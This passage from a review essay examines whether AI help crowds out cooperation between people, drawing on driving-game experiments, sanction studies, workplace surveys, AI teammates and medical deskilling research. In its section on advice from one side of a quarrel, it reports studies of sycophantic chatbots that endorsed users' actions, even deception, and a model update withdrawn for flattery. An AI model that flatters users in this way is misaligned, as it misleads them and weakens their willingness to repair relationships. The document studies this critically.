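Without autosteering, a driver who expects the other to keep going does better by pulling over (7 rather than 0). With autosteering, going straight is better whether the other driver goes straight (8 rather than 7) or pulls over (10 rather than 7). So both go straight, both cars swerve, and the pair earns 16. Taking turns would have earned them 17 per round, 10 for one and 7 for the other. Autosteering has turned chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, as Bolton and Katok's arbitrator did. An AI that turned down both sound systems whenever Joe and Marta held parties on the same night could create the same dilemma for them.

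Whether the pair loses anything depends on how well the machine swerves. They earn 2*b* − *c* per round by taking turns and 2*b* − 2*c\** by leaving it to autosteering, so taking turns is better only if *c\** is more than half of *c*. If *c\** were 1, the pair would earn 18 with autosteering and 17 by taking turns, so they would be right to stop taking turns for as long as the machine worked.

### Braking and steering

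In the main experiment, 15 pairs drove under each of eight conditions. Some cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once when another came close but left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had autosteering, both systems, or neither. Half the pairs could send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, messages available | How often drivers sent a message |
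|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

No pair with autosteering alone took turns in 300 rounds of driving. These drivers sped up, so even if one of them pulled over early, the other often had too little time to benefit. Many messages also arrived too late, after the cars had passed each other.

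The evidence that autobraking helps is weaker. Among pairs without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which just one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. That increase was statistically significant, but the increase in turn-taking was not. The contrast with autosteering still makes sense, because a stopped car gives both people time to see what the other intends but leaves them to settle who goes first. Shirado and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether a machine supports people's decisions or replaces them. On that view, an AI that asked Joe and Marta to wait an hour before replying to each other would do less harm than one that wrote the replies.

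Shirado and colleagues also tested whether autosteering affected turn-taking only by changing the payoffs. In cars with both autosteering and autobraking, they made the automatic swerve cost more than pulling over, which restored the reason to take turns. Yet these pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds when they could send messages, compared with 32.0% for pairs with autobraking alone. The researchers suggest that once a machine prevents crashes, people no longer see the road as a shared problem.

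The payoffs could still explain part of this difference. Suppose the automatic swerve now carries a penalty of 5, so that two drivers who both go straight get 5 each instead of 0. Without autosteering, going straight is the better choice only if the other driver is more than 70% likely to give way. With it, the threshold falls to 40%, because 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 equals the 7 from pulling over. Drivers had a reason to take turns, but they also had much less to lose if neither gave way.

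For similar reasons, I would be cautious about another figure. Shirado and colleagues used the paths the cars took to class 79.3% of the driving with autosteering as purely self-interested, compared with 13.6% of the driving without assistance. But when both drivers know that the cars can't crash head-on, the same person could choose to go straight at the other driver without caring any less about them.

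The drivers with autosteering also earned more. When messages were available, they made $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 for drivers without assistance. They also earned more than the drivers in other conditions who took turns, so the game may have been closer to the version in which *c\** is 1, where the pair loses nothing by relying on the machine. Autosteering also let people drive faster, which the simple payoff table doesn't account for.

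Shirado and colleagues describe the gap in earnings as a 14.7% surcharge that the unassisted drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But those drivers didn't choose to pay it, since the researchers assigned them to cars without autosteering. The survey after the game gives better evidence that reciprocity had some value of its own. Regardless of their earnings, drivers were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, and higher earnings did not make them more satisfied with their partners.

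### Switching the steering off

For the withdrawal experiment, Shirado and colleagues recruited another 30 pairs, all of whom could send messages. Fifteen pairs drove without assistance for five rounds and then got autosteering. They soon gave way less often, drove faster and sent fewer messages. The other 15 pairs started with autosteering and lost it after round five. The researchers told both drivers about the change, so each knew that the cars could now crash head-on. Even so, they did not give way significantly more often than would be expected if they had kept autosteering, and their driving and messaging did not change significantly either.

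This looks like crowding out, because the drivers again had good reason to take turns and didn't start doing so. But Shirado and colleagues compared them with pairs who kept autosteering, whereas a withdrawal test requires a comparison with pairs who never had it. Suppose pairs with autosteering give way in 5% of rounds, pairs who have just lost it in 15%, and pairs who never had it in 50%. With only 15 pairs in a group, the rise from 5% to 15% could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and the researchers would report no recovery although people had begun to recover. The pairs who lost autosteering would still give way far less often than those who never had it. I think that is the most likely reading of the real results too, although we can't tell from them how large the shortfall was.

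It is also unclear whether the drivers had lost something or had never learned it. Pairs who drove unassisted from the start had five rounds to work out an arrangement before round six, when the pairs who lost autosteering had to begin. If the latter behaved like beginners, autosteering had delayed their learning, much as Bolton and Katok's arbitrator seems to have done, but if they behaved worse, they had picked up a habit from it that got in the way. Shirado and colleagues have published their data, which include thirty pairs who started out unassisted with messages available, so other researchers could compare the two groups without recruiting anyone.

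The other big limitation is that the researchers watched for recovery during no more than two and a half minutes of driving, since each round lasted at most 30 seconds. People may have needed longer to notice that the old approach no longer worked. Autosteering is also very simple and never explains anything or proposes a compromise. It is more like an arbitrator who steps in when two people hold firm than an adviser or a coach.

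### Virtual cars and suggested messages

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) returned to the same game in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, with 120 pairs, half driving robot cars and half driving virtual ones. Unassisted pairs with virtual cars took turns in 15.3% of rounds without messages and 17.3% with them. With autosteering, nobody took turns with either kind of car. The figure for unassisted robot cars with messages is 24.7%, the same as in 2023, so some of those sessions may be the same ones. This makes the virtual half more useful as a replication.

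The drivers' comments help explain the numbers. One driver with autosteering "wasn't really concerned about the other driver", and another let the system choose when to avoid the other car, trusting it to pick the best moment. Drivers without it often wrote "we" and described trying to set up a pattern of cooperation, sometimes with a partner who never caught on. These comments support the claim that autosteering displaces reciprocity, but they don't show whether the effect lasts after autosteering is removed, because no pair lost it partway through.

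In the talk *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) described the outcome as "AI-powered individualism", in which people and their machines coordinate successfully even though the people themselves don't want to. As a remedy, Shirado proposes building AI around the relationship between two people instead of around each person separately.

Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025), in *Relational AI*, tested this with a language model. They surveyed 482 people about their views and paired each with someone who either shared those views or didn't. The pairs then chatted, some with no help, some with suggested messages based on their own views and style, and others with suggestions that took account of whether their partner agreed with them. After the chat, each pair played a prisoner's dilemma.

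People cooperated more with those who agreed with them, and suggestions based only on the user's views widened that gap. Suggestions that took the partner into account raised cooperation between people who disagreed to the same level as between people who agreed. If Joe's assistant bases its suggestions only on how tired he is, it may help him write a message that makes Marta less willing to help him. Suggestions that also account for her side could leave them on better terms.

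The game came after the suggested messages, so the benefit outlasted the help at least briefly. But the benefit was trust in one particular partner, which the AI had just helped to build. To find out whether people had become better or worse at talking to opponents, the researchers would have to pair them with someone new and give them no suggestions.

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) studied groups rather than pairs in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*. In 60 sessions, 557 people discussed controversial political topics over several rounds and could change groups. Some got AI suggestions tailored to their own position, and others got suggestions that included their group's perspectives. The type of suggestion affected how groups formed. This design could be adapted to study norms by switching off the suggestions for a whole session to see whether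 a mixed group stays together without them.

### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how many parents arrived late at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres cancelled the fine with a notice on the board and no explanation, which left four weeks to look for a recovery. The other four centres never had a fine, so the study was a proper test of the effect of withdrawing it.

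| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The sample was only ten centres, but the pattern was consistent. All six fined centres had more late parents in the last four weeks than in the first four, and none of the unfined centres did. If the fine had made no difference, randomly choosing six of the ten centres to fine would have had a 1 in 210 chance of picking exactly the six that got worse.

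Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract specified a closing time but not what would happen if they missed it. A parent who came late too often might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine suggested that the worst that could happen was a charge of 10 shekels, when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 an hour. Over two or three weeks, parents tested this by coming late more and more often, and found that nothing else happened. They still knew this after the centres cancelled the fine.

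The paper's title suggests another explanation, that the fine turned lateness from an imposition on a teacher into a service with a price, so cancelling the fine would not have restored the old guilt. Both explanations predict that lateness stays high after the fine ends, but only this one involves a loss of goodwill. On the information account, the parents were as considerate as before and had merely learned how little the centre would do about lateness. An AI service could have a similar effect by telling every resident exactly what happens to people who play drums after ten. If very little happens, closing the service would not restore the uncertainty that had kept some residents quiet.

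The day-care result has also proved hard to reproduce. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tested it in a survey and found that fines deterred people, as ordinary economic theory predicts. They saw very little sign that fines crowded out social motives, and respondents returned to their original behaviour once the fine was gone. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment, which matters because many of the parents in Haifa might also have predicted that a fine would make them punctual.

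A French city that fined late parents also got a result contrary to Haifa's after a year. It had involved parents in planning the scheme and told them how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had less reason to treat the fine as a cheap price for being late, and they knew worse could follow. We can't learn from this case what happens when a fine ends, but it suggests that the Haifa result depended on the fine being small and coming with little explanation.

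Even without these doubts, the fine would be an imperfect model of a highly cooperative AI. It made behaviour worse from the start, so the centres had no benefit to lose when they cancelled it. A closer comparison is a measure that makes people cooperate while it lasts.

### Sanctions and contracts that end

Laboratory experiments on sanctions come closer to this. In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) argued that a penalty for selfish behaviour can make people think that others cooperate only to avoid it. In a social dilemma, people who had experienced a sanction trusted the rest of their group less than people who had not. The sanction also reduced cooperation when trust had initially been high.

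Trusting groups have more to lose, as a simple case shows. Suppose seven of the ten people in the residents' association would pay their £10 without any penalty. Everyone could then see that seven people paid willingly, but with a penalty all ten pay, and nobody can tell who would have paid anyway. When the penalty ends, each of the seven has to guess how many others will keep paying. If they guess too low, some of them will stop paying, even though they are as generous as before.

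The same suspicion can make a sanction hard to remove. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* that people strongly supported a sanction that was already in place, whatever feedback they received. Having the sanction also made them more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. Mulder and colleagues suggest that a sanction can create the need for itself, and that the consequences may be irreversible. This would be a form of hysteresis without any loss of skill. Joe and Marta's neighbours might vote to keep an AI that monitors noise because living with it had convinced them that they couldn't manage without it.

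Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found in two experiments that cooperation fell significantly after groups lost their system of rewards or punishments. That fall alone is weak evidence of crowding out, since it would also happen if the sanctions had worked and left people as they were before. But the researchers also tested a moral appeal to cooperate, which was as effective as the sanctions and produced cooperation that was more likely to last. Trust helped explain the difference. If people contribute because someone asked them to, others can still take it as a sign of goodwill.

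Kuwabara counts Malhotra and Murnighan's contract experiment among the studies suggesting that strong, conspicuous enforcement leaves people less trusting once it is gone. Research on real firms is more mixed. Contracts can undermine trust, but they can also clarify what each side has to do and give partners a chance to learn about each other. A company that has spent five years delivering under a detailed contract may know its customer well enough to continue without one.

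These experiments suggest that Joe and Marta's ten o'clock rule is more likely to survive the loss of the AI if it only asked Marta to keep the rule than if it fined her for breaking it. This is an extrapolation, because the appeals in the laboratory did not come from an AI. Marta might ignore a request from an AI that she would have respected from Joe, or Joe might credit the AI with persuading her.

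### What an outage could show

An AI outage could serve as a natural experiment, because it takes the help away without the researchers' involvement. Unlike most laboratory studies, it would affect everyone who relied on the service, so researchers could study a building's norms as well as Joe's skills. A technical failure is also unlikely to affect only buildings where people already quarrel. Bans are harder to interpret, because an employer or town may ban AI in response to trouble people were already having with it.

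Short outages have a different problem, which is that people may wait for them to end. If Joe expects his assistant back on Thursday, he may put off complaining until then. Settlements could then drop during the outage because he was waiting, even if he was still able to talk to Marta. A ban with no end date would remove this reason for waiting and also give people time to relearn what they had forgotten.

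Even a clean outage could mislead researchers who only compared settlement rates before and during it. In the earlier example of a town with 100 disputes a year, people without AI settle 90% of the 80 easy disputes and 30% of the 20 hard ones, or 78 in all. Suppose the AI has been handling 70 of the easy disputes, and people have meanwhile become worse at settling easy ones, so they would now settle only 80% of them. For simplicity, suppose the service then fails for a whole year.

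| Situation | Disputes left to people | Settled unaided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI working, skills have declined | 10 easy, 20 hard | 14 | 47% |
| AI down, skills have declined | 80 easy, 20 hard | 70 | 70% |
| Similar town that never had AI | 80 easy, 20 hard | 78 | 78% |

When the AI fails, the share of disputes that neighbours settle unaided rises from 47% to 70% because the easy disputes have come back to them. The increase doesn't show that they have become better at cooperating. They settle eight fewer disputes than they would have if the AI had never arrived.

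## How do people treat each other when an AI is at hand?

When an AI is available, people can take it questions and complaints they would once have taken to each other. The leadership researcher Zach Mercurio quoted a manager at a building materials company: "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot." Asking a colleague a question is a very small act of coordination, but people who ask each other small favours learn who is helpful and who keeps their word. They can use that knowledge when they have something harder to settle.

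### Asking the AI first

BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 American desk workers about using AI in place of colleagues. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83% reported turning to AI for quick information they would otherwise have got from a teammate, and for 37% it had replaced some routine chats or check-ins. A fifth habitually went to AI rather than to colleagues, and 49% said their teammates asked AI first and so came to them less often.

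These answers describe displacement. The researchers went further in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026, reporting that colleagues seemed to trust each other less and coordinate less well the more they relied on AI. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarised the finding as a drop in trust and coordination of at least 20%. But a single survey compares some workers with others, so it can't show that anyone's trust dropped or that AI was the reason.

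The cause could also run the other way, with people turning to AI because their colleagues are unhelpful. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *AI can weaken relationships between people*, replied, only partly in jest, that the colleagues might try being better colleagues. In Downes's office, the unhelpfulness came first. A manager once suggested that a co-worker help Downes with some coding, and the answer was "Just use Claude."

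Suppose a company has 50 people in helpful teams and 50 in unhelpful ones. In the helpful teams, 80% trust their colleagues and 10 people go to the AI first. In the unhelpful teams, 40% trust their colleagues and 40 people go to the AI first. Even if using AI has no effect on trust within either kind of team, 48% of the people who go to the AI first will trust their colleagues, compared with 72% of the rest. A survey of the company would show this 24-point gap, which would come entirely from differences between the teams.

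Another reason for caution is that the sponsor, BetterUp, sells coaching and so benefits if employers believe that AI is damaging their teams. After an earlier survey with the same Stanford laboratory, it estimated that shoddy AI-generated work costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year.

In the same survey, 71% of daily AI users rated their team as highly specialised, against 56% of infrequent users. The researchers attribute this to a false impression that comes from working beside a tool that seems to know everything. The ratings could also be accurate, since specialised teams may use more AI. If they are wrong, these workers are losing track of what their colleagues know. Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a group's shared sense of who knows what, which people update by asking each other things. Researchers could test this more directly by asking team members who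 could help with a given problem and comparing their answers with what the colleagues they name can do.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Randomly assigning people to stop using AI avoids the problem of what came first. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319 people). Dolan (2026) explains in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the one-day break made it harder for the comparison group to guess what the study was about. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

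Most of these people used AI for work and errands, and 84% named productivity as their main use. Yet those who stopped using it for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

The effect on loneliness was small, at about 0.10 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 46th. Zhao and colleagues had planned the study to detect effects three times as large, and when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to exaggerate it. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and they reported on their own moods and social lives. Only 500 of 625 finished the two weeks.

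Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI displaces everyday contact between people, and it is also some evidence against crowding out. Regular users of AI turned back to friends, relatives and co-workers within two weeks, so they were still able and willing to ask for help. Two weeks after going back to AI, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

The study isn't a full withdrawal test, because all the participants already used AI regularly. People who had never used it might have asked for help more readily, or known better whom to ask. The participants' friends and colleagues also kept their assistants, so the study can't show what would happen if a whole office lost them. And asking a colleague how to format a spreadsheet takes much less nerve than telling Marta that her drums wake the baby.

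### The AI in the group chat

An AI can also join the conversation. For *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, gave groups of students 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a storm. Partway through, the groups learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an AI that played a team member called Clever Lamarr.

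The AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups but added less new information than the students did. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) gives the students' scores.

| Average per student | Two students and an AI | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| How much they picked up on others' contributions | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| How much others picked up on theirs | 0.068 | 0.099 |
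| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The students with an AI responded to others about a third less. They also felt that voice and influence were less equally shared. The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. The more an AI dominated its group's chat, the less valued the students felt. The correlation was −0.52, but with only 16 groups, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8.

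Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, objects that the experiment tested a single talkative character, running on a small model, among strangers with no agreed roles. Nixon and colleagues never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its talkativeness caused the harm. The number of human teammates also differed, with one for each student in an AI group and two for each student in the other groups. I would want to see two more kinds of group, pairs of students with no AI and pairs joined by a person told to talk as much as Clever Lamarr. If the talkative person did as much harm, the problem would be talkativeness rather than AI.

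The students' responsiveness was lower from the start of the session and did not decline as it went on. This suggests that the AI's presence changed the conversation without wearing down the students' ability to listen. They might have paid each other full attention again as soon as the AI left, but nobody tested this by removing it.

### Teams with an unhelpful AI

In a longer study, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 48 students in 17 teams worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. This time the researchers limited the AI to around 30% of the turns. In nine teams, it questioned agreements the students reached too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions others had overlooked, but it could not propose solutions.

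The students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But they also reported after each session how well their team had combined ideas, built on each other's suggestions and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the encouraging AI began below the others on this measure and ended above them.

The encouragement may have worked slowly, or the students may have become closer by putting up with an unhelpful AI teammate together. Nixon and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because the teams that found their AI least helpful improved most. With 17 teams, they couldn't separate this pattern from the effect of the AI's role. Every team also had an AI, so five weeks of getting to know each other might have done as much for the students as either version of it.

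*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that varied how human an AI sounded and how helpful it was. Teams were most cohesive, judging by their use of words such as "we" and "they", when the AI was unhelpful and sounded robotic. An unhelpful AI that sounded human disrupted teams. The proposed explanation is that people can easily exclude a robotic voice from the group and unite against it, but find this harder when the voice sounds human.

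Pronouns are a crude measure of a team's cohesion. But if the explanation is right, a good AI could hurt cohesion more than a bad one, because a pleasant and useful teammate gives the others nothing to unite against. Improving the AI wouldn't solve this problem.

### Replacing a teammate

A useful AI can also make a human teammate unnecessary. In a field experiment for *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems, alone or with a colleague and with or without AI. One person with AI did as well as two people without it. The AI users also reported more positive emotions, so the researchers suggest that AI can meet part of the social need that teammates usually meet.

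This result gives managers a reason to let people work alone. If many did so, employees would get less practice at reconciling different views, such as those of a chemist and a marketer. Some of that practice would disappear anyway, because the professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. *The Cybernetic Teammate* measured the quality of the work and how people felt, but not whether they collaborated worse afterwards.

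Replacing a person with a machine can immediately harm a team whose members have to act together. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski had teams play a cooperative video game and replaced one human player with an automated one. The teams performed worse and had more coordination failures. This is compatible with the product-idea experiment, because one person with a good source of suggestions can come up with a product idea, while players in a game have to anticipate what their partner will do next and may find a machine harder to read.

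### Who wrote this?

AI can affect trust between two people even if only one of them uses it. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% of the time if the employee had used it. The supervisors were not judging the report's quality, so they had little other information to base their decision on. The gap would probably be smaller between people who know each other's work.

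Atlassian, which sells software for teams, showed workers identical pieces of writing. When it told them that AI had helped, they rated the writer as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation.

These penalties give people a reason to hide their use of AI, and hidden use can harm people who don't use it. Suppose Joe writes Marta an apology himself. Marta believes that 90% of people who write their own apologies mean them, but only 50% of those who have an AI write them do. If she knows that Joe wrote his, she will be 90% sure that he means it. If she can't tell, and thinks AI writes half of all apologies, she will be only 70% sure, so other people's use of AI makes Joe's apology less convincing.

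This is the same problem as when Joe credits an app for Marta's quiet evenings, but with words instead of behaviour. It would make it harder for people to coordinate on their own, even if no one lost a skill. People could avoid it by apologising in person, which an AI can't yet do for them. The penalty may also shrink at work once nearly everyone uses AI for reports, because using it will then reveal little about how lazy someone is.

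### Advice from one side of a quarrel

Many people now describe a quarrel to a chatbot before they talk to the person they quarrelled with, though it is hard to say how many. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages; in their own sample, the figure was 3.2%. But the share of messages is a poor guide to the share of people who do this. If someone sends a chatbot 5,000 messages a year and 50 are about a falling-out with a sister, only 1% of their messages concern what may have been their most important disagreement that year.

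The chatbot gets one side of the story and may tend to agree with it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Those who got a flattering chatbot came away more convinced they were right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship.

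The participants answered after the conversation had ended, so the flattery affected their willingness to make peace at least briefly after they stopped talking to the AI. But Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, not with no AI. People who brood alone or complain to a loyal friend may also become surer that they are right. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not whether fewer of them went on to apologise, which matters more for crowding out.

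If Joe and Marta each consult a flattering chatbot, both will be less inclined to give way. A one-sided forecast had the same effect on the builder and the homeowner, leaving no settlement that both would accept. An adviser that also considered Marta's side might have the opposite effect. Claggett, Kraut and Shirado found that their suggested messages helped people who disagreed to cooperate.

People may not choose the AI that is best for their relationships, so the findings on flattering chatbots matter even though, I think, such a chatbot is by definition bad at cooperation. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that follows its users' ratings will therefore tend to produce more flattery. Developers also face some pressure to reduce it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update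 to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

### Taking advantage of obliging machines

An AI that always cooperates may tempt people to exploit it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) with nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas and similar games with either a person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated less with it.

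In the prisoner's dilemma that Joe and Marta faced, a player who defects against someone who cooperates gains 1 point, and the other player loses 3. Many people won't do that to another person. If the other player is a machine, they may reasonably think nobody loses anything.

That reasoning fails when the AI represents someone. If Joe's assistant offers to accept drums until eleven and Marta's assistant pushes for midnight, Joe is the one who loses an hour's sleep. Marta might never have asked him for that hour to his face. As more people bargain through AI delegates, their weaker scruples towards machines could extend to the people those machines represent. Whether this happens depends on how vividly Marta thinks of Joe when she deals with his software. The games can't settle the question because their AI partners played only for themselves.

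Later experiments give mixed results on how general the effect is. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) describe work by Makovi and colleagues, who found a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Letting players punish each other raised cooperation, but only a combination of rewards and punishments removed the machine penalty. By contrast, Bazazi and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI partners in a prisoner's dilemma.

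People who can choose their partners may come to prefer AI ones. In *Humans Learn to Prefer Trustworthy AI over Human Partners* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran experiments in which 975 people chose between human and AI partners after exchanging messages. The bots behaved more generously than the humans. When nobody knew who was a bot, this gave the bots no advantage, because participants credited humans with the bots' good behaviour and blamed bots for the humans' bad behaviour. When the researchers labelled the bots, people avoided them at first but gradually learned to prefer them.

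Reliable bots could crowd out cooperation between people if they are chosen as partners most of the time. People build a reputation for reliability by being chosen and then keeping their word, so a trustworthy newcomer would get fewer chances to do so. Competition from the bots could also have the opposite effect, by giving people a reason to become more reliable. Hidden bots that are generous could lead people to think better of each other than they deserve. This might encourage cooperation until somebody relied on a neighbour who was less generous than the bots.

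### Mixed groups

Mutzner and colleagues expected an AI member to weaken a group's norms but found no sign that it did. They put people into groups of four to play a public goods game, which works like the residents' association. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally. If all four players gave everything, each got 150 tokens. If three gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the fourth ended up with 212.5.

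Three members of each group were people and the fourth was a simple program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person. Across 236 participants, the average contribution differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions, and the statistical analysis ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more. In both conditions, people gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, a decline typical of these games. They gave more when the others had given more in the previous round.

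The players then played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group. Those who had been grouped with a player labelled "AI" were just as likely to cooperate as those who had not. This result is more relevant to crowding out than the contributions in the group game, because it shows that the label did not affect how people behaved afterwards.

However, the experiment could hardly have detected a harmful AI member. The fourth player was a program that gave all 100 tokens every round in some groups and nothing in others, yet this made no significant difference to what the people gave. They saw only the group's total, which mixed the program's contribution with everyone else's. It is therefore unsurprising that they didn't react to how the fourth player was labelled either.

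Mutzner and colleagues accept this limit, which is why they call the equivalence "bounded". They expect their result to apply where nobody can see who did what, as in large online communities. The residents' association would fit if it announced only how much it had raised. If it posted a list of names and amounts, Joe might be less forgiving of a bot that gave nothing than of a person who did the same, or less impressed by a bot that gave generously.

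The study also had no all-human groups, since participants who thought they were in one were playing with a program too. About 19% of participants had doubts about who was in their group, but excluding them did not change the main result. The AI was only another player, and didn't advise the others, propose how much each should give or penalise anyone who gave too little. The result is reassuring about people who cooperate alongside an AI for a quarter of an hour, but a residents' association would run a different risk if it let an AI collect the money and chase up those who hadn't paid.

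## Do negotiating and mediating skills fade when a machine does the work?

Suppose a residents' association lets an AI collect its money and chase late payers for five years. Then the service closes, and someone has to go door to door again. Ruth did the job before the AI arrived and may have lost the skill. Sam moved in later and never learned it. Priya still knows what to say but has lost the confidence to say it. The association may fail to collect the same payments whoever takes over, but Ruth needs practice, Sam needs teaching, and Priya may need only one successful visit.

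The term "deskilling" covers both Ruth's problem and Sam's, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a review of AI in medicine, calls Sam's "never-skilling". It adds "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes. This might happen to clients who learned to value their claims from a one-sided chatbot. The best measurements come from medicine, aviation, schools and programming, where a missed growth or a wrong answer is easier to count than a clumsy apology.

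### Losing a skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of those they did without AI.

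The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the new patients may have been healthier. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower share than before it arrived. If they had only become worse at working unaided, the AI should have made up for much of that.

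However, the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four centres. It was larger at the two centres that started with the highest rates. They acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell most at those two centres, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four.

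In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation called skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable tool may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The Polish doctors did find about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), but these are so rare that the study could have missed a large change. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues said their study was meant to generate hypotheses for proper trials to test.

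A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

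| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline.

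The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it, and the study couldn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last. They might have improved more without the AI, but testing that would require a comparison group.

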